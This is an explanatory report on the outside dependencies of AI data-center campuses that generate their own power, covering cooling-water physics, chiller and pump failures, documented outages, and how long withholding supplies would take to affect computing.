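# What AI campuses with their own power still depend on: water, cooling, fiber and replacement parts

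## What does an AI campus with its own power plant still need from outside?

An AI campus is a site of one or more data-center buildings, run as a single facility, whose computers train AI models and answer users' requests. These sites have usually bought their electricity from the public grid. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trucked gas generators to a site in Memphis, Tennessee, because a utility connection would have taken years. Many other developers have since done the same, and some of their planned campuses would have no grid connection, at least at first.

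A grid connection also gives the grid operator a way to control a campus. Michael Thomas notes in *Bypassing the Grid*, his June 2026 survey of these projects, that a 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect customers that draw more than 75 megawatts (MW) when the grid is under stress. ERCOT cannot cut power to a campus that runs on its own turbines, but the campus still depends on outsiders for much of what it needs to shed heat, exchange data with the rest of the world and replace worn-out machines.

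### From the generator to the outside air

Everything on a campus supports the GPU, the processor that does most AI computation. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the GPU in the same package and consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the GPU busy. A server combines several GPUs with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Servers are mounted in tall cabinets called racks, and cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of GPUs can work on one job.

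The developer Crusoe built the AI campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the computing load of each of the eight buildings at 103 megawatts, and the first building is estimated to hold about 50,000 GPUs. That is roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers and network, or about as much as an electric kettle running continuously. AI racks also give off more heat than traditional ones because they need 50 to 100 kilowatts rather than 5 to 10, according to T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network*.

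Suppose 100 units of electricity leave the campus's generators. Transformers and switchgear bring them to the buildings at a usable voltage. Batteries, which respond in milliseconds, handle jumps and drops in a training job's load that are too fast for any gas engine to follow. Some of the 100 units never reach a computer because they drive pumps, fans, refrigeration and lights, or turn into heat in the wiring. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness, the electricity that enters a facility divided by the electricity its computers use. AWS's *Georgia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an average of 1.14 for Amazon's North American data centers in 2025, which means that about 88 of the 100 units reach the computers. Abilene's share may be lower in hot weather. Its computing load is 824 MW and its planned total capacity is about 1,200 MW, or 69 in 100, though part of that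 gap is probably headroom for the worst hours of summer.

Inside the rack, power supplies convert the current to the low voltage that chips need, and the GPU uses the electricity to switch transistors. Practically all of that energy immediately becomes heat there, because a calculation stores none of it.

The campus must then remove that heat. At Abilene, liquid piped directly to the chips absorbs it, and a coolant distribution unit, a set of pumps with a heat exchanger, transfers it to the building's own water loop. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) describes this as a closed loop in which the same water recirculates without evaporating, and chillers (refrigeration machines) outside the building release the heat to the air. Many other data centers use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water and so need a steady supply of make-up water to replace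 it. In either design, a failure anywhere in the cooling system soon forces the chips to slow down or stop, because they produce heat as long as they run.

### Behind the meter is not the same as off the grid

"Behind-the-meter" power is electricity that a customer generates on its own side of the utility meter, with or without a grid connection. A power-independent campus may also be connected to the grid, but its own plant must be large enough to run its full computing load with the public grid disconnected.

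The equipment known to be at Abilene could not run the whole campus without the grid. *Stargate Abilene*, a case study by Thomas's market-intelligence firm, Cleanview, reports that Crusoe finished a 360 MW gas plant there in January 2026. In September, Crusoe's chief data center officer, Chris Dolan, put the plant at 300 MW and said the company was using both grid and on-site power while it waited for more grid capacity, according to Saxena's *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (2026). By then Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of computing load, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November. If the grid failed now, the 360 MW would have to power cooling as well as computers. That would keep about 38% of the computing load running at Amazon's average overhead, or about 30% at Abilene's own planned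 overhead.

This may be deliberate. Crusoe describes the turbines as ultimately a backup for a campus that draws mainly on the Texas grid. It has also ordered far more turbines, 29 from GE Vernova with nearly 1 gigawatt (GW) of capacity in all, without saying where they will go. Cleanview points out that these and the site's other turbines would together provide almost exactly the 1.2 GW that Abilene needs. The campus could then in theory power itself, but it would have almost no spare capacity when a turbine is down for repair. But Crusoe (2026) has also announced a second Abilene campus, with its own 900 MW plant for two buildings with 336 MW of computing load each, and some of the turbines could go there.

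Pacifico Energy (2025), the original developer of GW Ranch in Pecos County, West Texas, announced a campus "fully independent" of ERCOT, with 1 GW of gas power in 2028 and 5 GW in 2030. Two separate pipelines would bring the gas, and the plant would have two more generating units than it needs at any time. The state's air permit lists 35 turbines with a combined rating of 7.65 GW, against a nominal delivered output of 5 GW. That margin would let the plant lose several turbines and still carry the load.

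In August 2026 Amazon confirmed that it had bought the GW Ranch site. It now describes the campus as "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow", so Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, calls it disconnected from the grid "at least initially". His satellite image from late July shows cleared land. Amazon has registered three data-center buildings with the state, but there is no computing at the site yet.

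Across the industry, other campuses are also starting with their own plants and connecting to the grid later. Meta's campus in El Paso is to spend its first five years off the grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage Data Centers site in Sterling, Virginia, that has taken all of its power from eight on-site turbines since September 2025 and also intends to connect eventually. That plant has a capacity of 132 MW, so running without the grid has been shown to work at that scale, but it is still only a plan at the scale of GW Ranch.

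### How much of it exists

The first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* (February 2026) counted 46 US data centers that planned to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of 56 GW. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.) That was roughly 30% of all the data-center capacity then planned in the United States. By June the count had reached 59 sites and about 90 GW, but the share had fallen to a little over 25%, so total planned capacity must have grown even faster. In October, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* introduced a tracker, updated daily, that listed more than 100 plants. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives the latest figures, from late November: over 115 GW announced, 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating.

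About 4% of the announced capacity runs today. Crews are building perhaps another 14%, but that figure is less certain. Thomas's June survey classed only 1.1 GW of generation as under construction, but it also listed 7.8 GW at campuses where work on some part of the site had begun. The jump to 15.8 GW in five months may partly depend on which of these the count includes. The operating figure has better support. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that BloombergNEF, an energy consultancy that keeps its own list, found 2 GW of on-site gas power running at data centers worldwide in March. Cleanview's June total for the United States was also about 2 GW.

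The rest are permits and announcements, many of which will come to nothing. In Texas, developers held permits for 24 GW in November and had built or begun about 3 GW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Fermi America said on its website that its Project Matador, which at up to 17 GW would be larger than anything now standing, was under construction. But satellite images showed no noticeable activity there for months, because the company had no tenant and could not raise the money without one.

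### What still crosses the fence

Some people in the energy business doubt that isolated gas plants can run without interruption. Jigar Shah, an energy entrepreneur who helped manage federal energy investments under President Biden, said that technology companies "have not figured out even with unlimited funds" how to do it, according to The Independent's *Big Tech is building its own 'power grid'* in February. Even if he is wrong, and the power plant's fuel, turbines and upkeep never fail, the campus still needs the following.

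| Supply | What it does | When the campus needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up water | Replaces water that the cooling system evaporates, drains or leaks | Continuously with evaporative cooling; in small amounts, for maintenance, with a closed loop |
| Coolant, corrosion inhibitor, refrigerant | Carry heat away from the chips and protect the pipes | After a leak, or at routine servicing |
| Data links | Bring in requests, instructions and training data; carry out answers and finished models | Continuously for serving users and for jobs that span several campuses |
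| Replacement parts | Take the place of failed GPUs, memory, power supplies, pumps and fans | When something breaks |
| Technicians | Find faults, swap parts, service pumps and chillers | When something breaks, and on a maintenance schedule |
| Additional GPUs, racks and buildings | Add computing capacity | Only for growth |

The entries in the right-hand column depend on the campus's design and what it is computing. A site with cooling towers needs water continuously, while Abilene needs it mainly for maintenance once workers have filled the cooling loops. GW Ranch probably falls somewhere between the two. Amazon promises cooling there that minimizes water use "wherever possible" and draws on brackish groundwater that is unfit for drinking or irrigation. A campus that answers the public's questions needs its data links every second, but a training job that runs inside one campus, on data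 already stored there, could in principle continue without them for some time.

GPUs belong in two rows of the table because they can replace failed units or expand the cluster. If deliveries stop, expansion stops immediately, but existing computing capacity falls only once failures use up the spares. Technicians are harder to classify than any part, because closed cooling loops and chillers need regular maintenance even when nothing has failed. Crusoe lists water sampling and periodic pump and chiller maintenance among Abilene's routine work, and it expects its second campus there to create hundreds of permanent jobs.

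Texas recently showed that withholding something a campus needs only for growth, such as a new permit, does little to constrain machines that already run. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to pause all permits for data-center projects, and Cleanview saw no approvals of gas plants for them for almost two months. Developers still waiting for a permit had to keep waiting or risk building without one. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reported that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised a longer pause but said she could not stop data centers that already held their permits.

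### Time to effect and leverage

Time to effect is how long a campus takes to lose a given share of its computing after it loses a supply. The share has to be specified because the time can vary widely with it. Without replacement GPUs, a campus might lose 1% of its computing fairly soon but half only after years.

Stocks delay the effects of losing outside supplies. If a campus keeps 1,200 spare power supplies and uses 100 a month (invented numbers), its computing capacity starts to shrink only a year after deliveries stop. Substitutes, such as a second fiber route, a well inside the fence, or parts stripped from dead servers, also delay the effects. Any estimate of how soon a cutoff would affect the campus therefore has to account for its reserves and what its staff can improvise.

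Leverage is the ability to change what is done with compute by withholding something it needs. It helps if the loss has a quick effect, but speed alone does not provide leverage. Because cooling can fail within minutes, and an accident would do the same damage as a hostile act, engineers install spare pumps and chillers. Most cooling equipment is also on site and under the operator's control, so no outside supplier can suddenly withhold it.

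Replacement chips come from other companies, which could refuse to ship them, but a refusal would have little effect on this month's computing. The operator would have time to draw on its stocks, look for another source, or finish the work it wanted the compute for. The threat of a refusal can still matter to an operator who plans to run a campus for a decade, but a refusal would take years to have much effect, so it is of little use for stopping a particular training run within days.

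## How much water does cooling need, and can a campus do without it?

Some AI campuses could lose their water supply for months with little effect on computing, while others would have to start switching off machines within days or even hours. The difference depends mostly on the last part of the cooling system, which releases heat to the outside air.

The earlier parts of the cooling system vary less. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through a cold plate (a hollow metal block pressed against the GPU) and absorbs the chip's heat. A coolant distribution unit then transfers the heat to the building's water loop. The coolant and the water normally circulate in closed loops, so very little of either is used up.

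The building's loop then has to release its heat through one of several kinds of equipment. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through moving air, and the part that evaporates cools the rest. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow air over the pipes, and evaporates no water. An air-cooled chiller also evaporates no water, but it can make the liquid colder than the outside air.

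The phrase "closed loop" in company announcements is therefore ambiguous, because a campus can have a closed loop at every GPU and still evaporate a great deal of water outside. In *Understanding water use at Microsoft datacenters*, Microsoft says its chip-level loops eliminate evaporation, but also says they work with all three of its cooling methods, one of which is evaporative.

### How much water evaporation takes

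At around 30°C, a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.43 megajoules (MJ) as it evaporates. A campus that produces 100 MW of heat has to remove 100 MJ every second. If evaporation removed all of it, the campus would evaporate 100 ÷ 2.43, or about 41 kilograms of water a second, which is about 3,600 cubic meters (940,000 gallons) a day. Real cooling towers evaporate somewhat less because part of the heat warms the passing air.

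The supply has to be larger than the evaporation, because the minerals in the water stay behind. If operators did nothing, the water in the tower would get saltier until scale coated the equipment, so they drain some of it and replace it with fresh water. The "cycles of concentration", C, is the ratio between the saltiness of the tower's water and that of the fresh supply. When the system is in balance, the salt that arrives in the make-up water equals the salt that leaves through the drain. The drained water is C times as salty, so its volume must be 1/C of the make-up. The rest of the make-up evaporates, which gives

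make-up = E × C/(C − 1),

where E is the evaporation. With C = 5, the 100 MW campus needs about 4,400 cubic meters a day (1.2 million gallons). With C = 2 it needs about 7,100. Poor water therefore costs more water: a tower fed with brackish groundwater, which Amazon plans to use at GW Ranch, could not concentrate it as many times unless the campus first took out some of the salt.

The 4.3 million gallons calculated above is consistent with the industry's rough estimates. Oracle (2026) cites a benchmark from the Uptime Institute, a data-center standards body, that evaporative cooling uses millions of gallons a year for each megawatt of computing.

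Suppose the 100 MW campus has a full tank of 10,000 cubic meters, perhaps 36 meters across and 10 meters tall. If the supply stopped, the tank would last about 54 hours. Operators could extend that to about 67 hours by closing the drain and accepting some scale, and further by computing less, since cooling uses less water when the computers produce less heat. At a campus with Abilene's 824 MW of computing load, cooled entirely by evaporation, the same tank would last six and a half hours.

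However, water is cheap to store, so an operator could prepare for losing its supply for a few weeks. A month's make-up water for the 100 MW campus would fit in a pond 4 meters deep that covers 3.3 hectares (8 acres). The 824 MW campus would need about 27 hectares, which is large but plausible on a rural site.

### Dry coolers and hot weather

Evaporation is attractive for cooling because it works well in hot, dry air. The lowest temperature it can reach is the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer with its bulb wrapped in wet cloth and air blowing past. On a 40°C afternoon with 20% humidity, that is about 23°C, and a cooling tower can bring water to within a few degrees of it. The advantage shrinks in humid air because water evaporates less readily.

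A dry cooler cannot bring the liquid below the temperature of the air. On the same afternoon, its coolant would leave at well over 40°C. If the chips can accept liquid that warm, dry coolers are enough all year, and newer systems increasingly accept warmer liquid. Otherwise, the campus needs chillers for at least the hot hours, and chillers use a lot of electricity. A chiller that moves four units of heat per unit of electricity would draw 25 MW to remove 100 MW of heat, and its efficiency falls as the outside air gets hotter.

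Hybrid designs use outside air most of the time and evaporate water only in hot weather. Microsoft says it can cool many of its data centers with outside air alone when the temperature is below 29°C (85°F). In Georgia, it evaporates water on roughly the 55 hottest days of the year.

| Design | Make-up water for 100 MW of heat | Electricity for heat rejection | Limit in hot weather |
|---|---|---|---|
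| Evaporative tower | About 4,400 cubic meters a day at C = 5 | Fans and pumps | Weaker in humid air |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Occasional top-ups | Fans and pumps | Coolant stays warmer than the air |
| Closed loop with air-cooled chillers | Occasional top-ups | About 25 MW at a 4:1 ratio, plus fans and pumps | Power demand peaks on the hottest afternoons |
| Hybrid | None on cool days, up to a tower's rate on hot ones | Fans and pumps | Needs water exactly when it is hot |

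The hybrid's annual water use can be a misleading guide to how long it could run without a water supply. A 100 MW site that evaporated at the full rate on 55 days a year would use 85% less water than one that did so every day, but the 10,000 cubic meter tank would still last only 54 hours in a heat wave. How soon a water cutoff would affect the site therefore depends on the season. A cutoff in January might have no effect until May or June.

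### What the companies and the meters report

Crusoe says each of Abilene's eight buildings took one million gallons from the city's supply for its first fill, and it expects maintenance to use about 12,625 gallons per building per year. If the company's figures are right, cooling towers serving the same computing load would use as much water in 20 hours as the whole campus needed for its first fill, and as much in about 15 minutes as the campus would need for a year's maintenance.

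Other closed-loop campuses have similar projections, with larger fills. Crusoe's *Water stewardship at our data centers* puts the fill for a typical system at 1.7 million gallons. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is to run entirely on fuel cells on site. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) gives a fill of about 2.5 million gallons of non-potable water for each of four buildings, spread over two to three years, and then top-ups of 0 to 1,000 gallons a year. Oracle's *Project Jupiter water facts* (2026) adds another 960,000 gallons to start up the fuel cells. The building fills and start-up water make up the 11-million-gallon fill. Ferreira (2026) reported local concern about that fill in *Project Jupiter AI data center build raises concerns about water usage*.

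Oracle's top-up figure looks optimistic because it is less than a tenth of what Crusoe expects for a single building at Abilene, and one accident can exceed it several times. In November 2026, 5,000 to 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol, a heat-transfer fluid, spilled from SpaceXAI's data center in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center*. Companies disagree about how long the liquid in a loop lasts. Crusoe says a well-kept loop never has to be drained completely, while Microsoft expects to replace the water at its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about every six years, according to The Daily Reporter (2026).

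But trucks could deliver even the larger of these amounts. Oracle says tankers bring the first fill for its closed-loop designs. If a tanker holds 5,000 gallons, one of the Jupiter buildings would need 500 loads over two or three years, and an Abilene building would need about three a year for maintenance. A 100 MW campus with cooling towers, however, would need a truck every six minutes, day and night.

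Mount Pleasant falls between these extremes. Microsoft expects the finished campus to use 8.44 million gallons a year and return about 6 million of them to the municipal system. Microsoft (2025) promised "mostly zero-water cooling solutions" in a brochure on its Wisconsin sites, with different cooling for a smaller fraction of the servers. That fraction matters on hot days. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that Microsoft projected average use of roughly 15,000 gallons a day but 468,000 on the hottest days, about 30 times as much. At that peak rate, the campus would use its 8.44 million gallons for the year in 18 days. If evaporation accounts for the peak, that much water could remove about 40 MW of heat at five cycles of concentration.

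Jonathan Noble, a Microsoft executive, nonetheless told the broadcaster that most of the company's other Wisconsin projects would be "closed-loop" and therefore comparable to Mount Pleasant. By contrast, Vantage Data Centers expects its campus in Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, to use about 22,000 gallons of water on its peak day.

All of these are projections, but there are meter readings for xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Daily Memphian's *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025) found from the site's utility bills that water use peaked at about 381,000 gallons a day between August 3 and September 4, 2025. Early projections had been above a million. The figure is an average over a billing period, so use may have been higher on the hottest days. At five cycles of concentration, 381,000 gallons a day would remove about 32 MW of heat, probably only a modest part of what Colossus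 produces. The site still needs that water continuously, and a 10,000 cubic meter tank would supply it for a week.

### Where the water comes from

Municipal systems supply 97% of the water that US data centers use, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). The Abilene campus filled its cooling loops from the city supply, and Racine's water utility serves Mount Pleasant. Oracle's non-potable water and Amazon's brackish groundwater are exceptions. Both reduce competition with households, but the campuses may still need a supplier or a permit.

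xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI, has been trying to replace drinking water with treated sewage. Colossus takes its water from Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city utility, which pumps it from the Memphis Sand Aquifer. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) describes a plant that would treat wastewater for industrial use instead. The engineering firm that designed it, Gresham Smith, expects most of the reused water to evaporate in cooling. The plant would also supply a nearby power station.

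The company announced the plant in February 2025 and started work that September, but construction stalled in April 2026 while it prioritized its newer Colossus 2 data center. Oladimeji (2026) reports that the company has told local officials work will resume by the first quarter of 2027. The plan was then for an $80 million plant with a capacity of 13 million gallons a day. By September the company put the cost at $360 million and the capacity at 10 million gallons a day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026). It claimed that the plant would spare the aquifer 3.64 billion gallons a year, which assumes full capacity every day.

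Ten million gallons a day could remove about 850 MW of heat by evaporation, so the plant would make a big difference if SpaceXAI finished it. The campus would still depend on the city, because the wastewater would come from a municipal treatment plant. Until the new plant opens, Colossus continues to use drinking water.

### Refusals and interruptions

A water supplier can refuse a campus cooling water before it is built. The Imperial Irrigation District in southern California refused cooling water to a planned 330 MW data center, and the developer sued. *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that the developer hopes to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland. Utilities elsewhere in the state also reserve the right to refuse. The California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* states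 that its members do not approve large requests automatically and that existing customers come first.

Tucson, Arizona, has gone furthest. In August 2025 its city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data-center complex then linked to Amazon, partly because of its water use. Amazon later withdrew, but the developer, Beale Infrastructure, carried on. In April 2026 the city found that a contractor had taken city drinking water to control dust at the site. It revoked the contractor's meter and demanded the return of 2 acre-feet, about 650,000 gallons, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Tucson cuts off water for Project Blue, demands payback*. The city manager wrote that Tucson would provide no city resources for the project. Beale replied that it was getting non-drinking water elsewhere. In July, after a public backlash, a recycling business also stopped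 selling water to the construction crews (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). These refusals made the project harder to build but had not ended it.

A closed-loop campus may be most exposed to its water supplier during construction. In Fayetteville, Georgia, a campus being built by the data-center company QTS used more than 29 million gallons, over three times Abilene's entire first fill, through two connections that the county was not monitoring properly. QTS says the finished campus will use no water for cooling. Jacobs reports in *A data center used 29 million gallons of water without a bill* that the county traced the problem after residents complained of low pressure. A supplier cannot ration water that it does not know it is supplying. The county sent a bill for $147,474 but waived all penalties, showing little wish to punish a large customer.

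Data centers that are already running face a different risk. In June 2026, data centers in Virginia came under the same drought restrictions as other water customers (Heckt 2026, *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions*). Those restrictions limit supply, but they are much milder than a shutoff aimed at a particular campus. Accidents caused the documented losses of cooling at running data centers.

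In San Antonio, Texas, a broken water main disabled half of the air-conditioning units at a data center run by the hosting company Peer 1. Data Center Knowledge's *Water Main Breaks* describes temperatures rising slowly while staff brought in temporary units and prepared to shut down servers. The utility restored the water in time. A partial loss of cooling can leave staff time to improvise, as it did in this older case, but AI racks produce far more heat and would leave them less time.

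Asheville, North Carolina, is a better test of what happens when a data center has power but no water. After Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, the city's water system failed, which shut down cooling at the federal government's main archive of climate and weather data. The building still had electricity, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Helene Knocked Out a Key Facility for Monitoring the Global Climate*. The archive took in no new data after September 26. Two weeks later, its director said that staff were looking for alternatives to the existing cooling system, according to WHQR's *World's largest environmental data center remains offline after Helene* (2024). NOAA (2024), which runs the archive, announced on October 29 that its systems were back online. The network provider had also failed, so water was not the only cause of the outage. But a federal facility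 with a strong reason to restart still took a month to do so, and its computing load was surely tiny compared with an AI campus's.

### What a dry campus costs

A closed cooling loop that ends in dry coolers or air-cooled chillers needs water only occasionally. A chip-level loop that ends in a cooling tower needs it regularly, and a hybrid system needs it regularly only during the hot season.

Crusoe acknowledges that its Abilene design has higher lifecycle and maintenance costs, which it says is why such systems are uncommon at that scale. Electricity is probably a large part of the cost. If chillers had to handle all the heat from 824 MW of computing and moved four units of heat for each unit of power, they would draw about 206 MW. That is more than half the gap between Abilene's computing load and its planned total capacity, and more than the entire output of the 132 MW plant that powers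 Vantage's Virginia site. A grid-connected campus can buy this power on hot afternoons, but a power-independent campus has to own the turbines that produce it. Its operators avoid depending on a water utility but need more generators, more refrigeration equipment and more people to maintain them.

They would have to make most of this exchange at the design stage. A campus built around towers could add chillers later, but that would require space, electrical capacity and a long construction job, which could not be finished in the two days that a tank provides. A hybrid could compute less on hot days instead, which is cheaper. A site with Microsoft's Georgia cooling pattern would lose 15% of the year's computing if it lost its water permanently and shut down completely on all 55 hot days. The real loss would probably be smaller, since outside air could still cool some of the machines at night.

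## What happens when chillers, pumps or coolant fail?

A liquid-cooled GPU may have to slow down within seconds if its coolant stops flowing. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the GPU may not have to slow down for tens of minutes, because the water already in the pipes can absorb a lot of heat. Worn compressors and aging coolant usually take months or years to affect computing.

### How the machinery moves heat

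A chiller moves heat from cool water to warmer outside air, the opposite of the way heat flows by itself. It uses a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature when kept at low pressure. In the evaporator, liquid refrigerant boils and absorbs heat from the building's water. The compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outside air. In the condenser, the vapor gives up its heat to that air and turns back into liquid. The liquid then passes through an expansion valve, which lowers its pressure and cools it, and returns to the evaporator.

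The compressor needs more electricity the further it has to raise the temperature. Even a perfect chiller can move at most

T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

units of heat per unit of electricity, with the evaporator and condenser temperatures in kelvins. For an evaporator at 15°C (288 K) and a condenser at 50°C (323 K), the limit is 288 ÷ 35, or about 8. Real machines achieve perhaps half of that.

Pumps move the coolant that carries heat from the chips to the chillers. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) has its own pumps, which push liquid through the racks, and valves set how much each rack receives. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks that share one CDU and treats the pump's capacity as a fixed total, so extra flow to one rack can leave less for the others. Opening a valve too quickly can cause a pressure surge that damages the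 pipes, so the controls have to share out the flow without sudden changes.

Operators usually install spare machines. Engineers write this as N+1 or N+2, where N is the number of machines that can carry the full load and the number after the plus sign is the number of spares. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) reports that large sites commonly have N+1 or N+2 coolant distribution units (CDUs).

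### How long the chips can wait

In an air-cooled server, fans keep blowing room air over the chips after the chillers stop, and the air, metal and building must warm up before the chips get much hotter. In a liquid-cooled server, a chip gives almost all its heat to a thin stream of liquid. When that stream stops, the heat has little to flow into except the cold plate and the small amount of liquid inside it.

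The temperature then rises at a rate of

P ÷ (m × c),

where P is the heating power, m is the mass that absorbs the heat and c is its specific heat. Suppose a 1,000-watt GPU has a half-kilogram copper cold plate that holds 50 grams of water. The copper and water together absorb about 400 joules for each degree of warming, so they warm by 2.5°C a second. If the GPU can get 25°C hotter before it has to slow down, it has about 10 seconds. The real time could be shorter because heat takes a moment to spread through the plate.

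*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same formula to a whole 25-kilogram, 5-kilowatt computing unit and gets about a minute for the same 25°C rise. The unit is meant for space, but the calculation also works on the ground. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling systems, says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second.

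There are fewer measurements than estimates of how soon liquid-cooled servers slow down after losing coolant flow. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, cites tests in which this took about 30 seconds. Modern GPUs probably have less time, because the tested servers were rated at no more than 160 watts, according to ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*. The paper calls for new tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts.

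*Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) also compares cold plates with immersion tanks, which hold whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid in a tank can absorb heat for much longer than cold plates can. An air-cooled room can last even longer without cooling. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, chilled water failed at around 11 a.m. on June 15, 2021, and software started shutting down computers at about 1 p.m. (Latif, 2021, *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21*).

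| What stops | Time before computing suffers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through ordinary cold plates | Seconds | Davis and Bizo's estimate |
| Flow through cold plates in which the coolant boils | 30 to 60 seconds | Davis and Bizo's estimate |
| Pumps for an immersion tank | Minutes, often tens of minutes | Davis and Bizo's estimate |
| Cooling for an air-cooled data center | At least a minute, often several | ASHRAE's summary of usual practice |
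| Chilled water for one Brookhaven room | About two hours | Latif's record of the outage |

Ride-through time is the time between a cooling failure and the point when computing is affected. It is much longer if the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, because the chips' heat then spreads through all the water in the loops. If the million gallons (3,800 cubic meters) of water in one of Abilene's buildings all circulated and absorbed the full 103 MW of computing heat, the water would take about 26 minutes to warm by 10°C.

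Storage tanks can extend this time, and Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends them on both the chip loop and the building loop. But the Abilene building would need more than 50 times its present volume of water to last a whole day with the same 10°C rise, so tanks can give staff time to start a spare chiller but not to wait for a new one.

Many data centers have batteries for their computers but not for their cooling, according to Davis and Bizo. After a power failure, the pumps may stop for up to a minute while generators start. Air-cooled servers can tolerate that, but GPUs on cold plates may not. Working generators remove this danger, but they don't help if a pump breaks. A second pump can keep the coolant flowing if it is already running or starts very quickly. ASHRAE reports that losing part of the flow has a much smaller effect than losing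 all of it.

GPUs normally slow down or shut down to prevent damage, so a brief loss of coolant flow won't necessarily destroy them. If a training job is interrupted, it can restart from its last saved state. Cooling problems cause only a small share of all training interruptions.

### The outage that stopped CME

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, a tenant there and one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The site never lost power, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), so the outage shows what could happen at a campus whose power plant is working.

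CyrusOne first blamed a machinery failure but later said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. According to Bloomberg's account of a confidential report, published in Carrier Management (2025), workers had switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before Thanksgiving, and the cooling system became overloaded. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail.

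*Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported that the temperature inside CyrusOne's data center passed 38°C (100°F). CME announced the trading halt at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on Thanksgiving, and its markets stayed closed for more than 10 hours. CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because it expected a short outage.

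It is unclear how many spare chillers the failed system had. *The Stack*, a technology publication, called the failure an "'N+2' data centre cooling outage" in a headline (de Wet, 2025). CyrusOne advertises N+2 cooling at Aurora, but for a plant with air-cooled chillers, which do not use cooling towers. The failure began in the towers, so the N+2 figure may describe a different plant on the campus.

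Even two spare chillers might not have helped, because a mistake in the shared cooling towers can affect every chiller at once. Spares are more useful when chillers fail independently. In that case, a plant that needs eight chillers and has ten, each out of order 1% of the time, would be short of cooling for only about an hour a year. The site, which is about 20 years old, also lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the workers' error. CyrusOne has since changed its cold-weather procedures and put more engineers on site, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it also added more backup cooling.

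### When a power dip stops the chillers

In August 2026, two dips in grid power, 25 minutes apart, set off a chain of chiller failures at a RadiusDC data center in Phoenix. The hosting company 1GServers, a tenant there, says in *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026) that planned work on a cooling tower made the outage worse. Heat spread to the electrical switchboard rooms and disrupted the breakers that feed customers' racks. Workers replaced damaged chiller parts, and a crane delivered a temporary chiller with its own generator.

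In July 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage drop in the Netherlands, followed by a breaker trip, led to a cooling failure, according to Google Cloud (2026). The failure interrupted some Google services for 14 hours and 55 minutes.

A campus with its own power plant can avoid disturbances on the public grid, but faults in its own electrical equipment can cause the same problems. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) traced another outage to one faulty backup power unit, which stopped all of its chillers and water pumps. Spare pumps offer little protection against such a failure if they depend on the same power unit.

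Other data centers can sometimes take over the work. When servers overheated at an AWS site in Northern Virginia in May 2026, the company moved traffic to other data centers in the region, according to The Stack. That can keep a service available, but a training job that needs tens of thousands of GPUs in one place is harder to move.

### Could warmer water replace chillers?

In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its new Vera Rubin system could take in water at 45°C. "With 45°C, no water chillers are necessary for data centers," he said, according to ACHR News. Shares in the chiller maker Johnson Controls fell 6.2% the next day, Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO's CES Talk* (2026) reported.

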